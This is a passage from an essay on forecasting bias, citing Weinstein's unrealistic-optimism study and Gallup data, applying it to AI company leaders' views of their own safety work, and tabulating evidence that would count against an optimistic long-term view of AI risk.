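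The second finding is that people expect their own lives to go better than other people's. Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances as 15% above average for good events, such as owning a home, and 20% below average for bad ones, such as having a heart attack before 40. They can't all have been right. People also feel better about their own lives than about their country. In January 2020, Gallup found that 90% of Americans were satisfied with their personal lives, but only 41% were satisfied with the way things were going in the United States.

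This bias doesn't explain the combined view, because both halves of that view are about society. Someone who is optimistic about herself and pessimistic about everyone else should also be pessimistic about everyone in the year 3000. The bias might explain why people who put the risk of extinction at 10% seem so calm, if they feel that the disaster will happen to others.

Unrealistic optimism may also affect how the heads of AI companies judge their own work. Weinstein found that students were especially optimistic about avoiding misfortunes they thought they could control. Amodei believes that people can control the risks of AI, and that Anthropic makes the world safer than it would be without the company. The heads of several rival companies could each believe the same about their own company, but they would be unlikely to all be right.

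Even a complete psychological explanation wouldn't settle whether the view is true, because a person with biased reasons may still be right. But someone who recognises herself in these studies could test her forecasts by listing the practical obstacles to a good year 3000, and then the practical ways people might get through the next thirty years. If her forecasts change much, they probably depended on which future she had pictured in detail.

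### What would count against the combined view

Someone who holds the combined view has at least two beliefs that could be wrong, and different evidence bears on each. For each belief she may rely on, the table gives one observation that should lower her confidence in it.

| What she believes | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The next few decades are dangerous | The technology she fears spreads widely for decades with few safeguards and does little harm |
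| A disaster is possible but unlikely | Narrow escapes happen far more often than her estimate implies |
| Survivors would rebuild | Countries that collapse stay poor for generations, even with outside help |
| The danger will end | New weapons keep appearing faster than defences against them |
| Warnings make people act | Governments and companies agree that a danger is serious and then speed up |
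| Things will go well if people take certain precautions | People take them and disaster strikes anyway |
| Technology will greatly improve life | Powerful AI exists for ten years and most major diseases remain uncured |

None of these would be decisive. Diseases might remain uncured because regulators were slow, and a country might stay poor because of bad government rather than because recovery is impossible. Still, someone who saw most of them happen and didn't change her forecasts could fairly be charged with holding an unfalsifiable view.

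The first row needs care because, as with Y2K, a quiet decade could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the danger was always small. She should therefore write down in advance which safeguards she considers necessary.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can observe test results but not a company's beliefs, so they could check such a promise much more easily if it were tied to a specific result.
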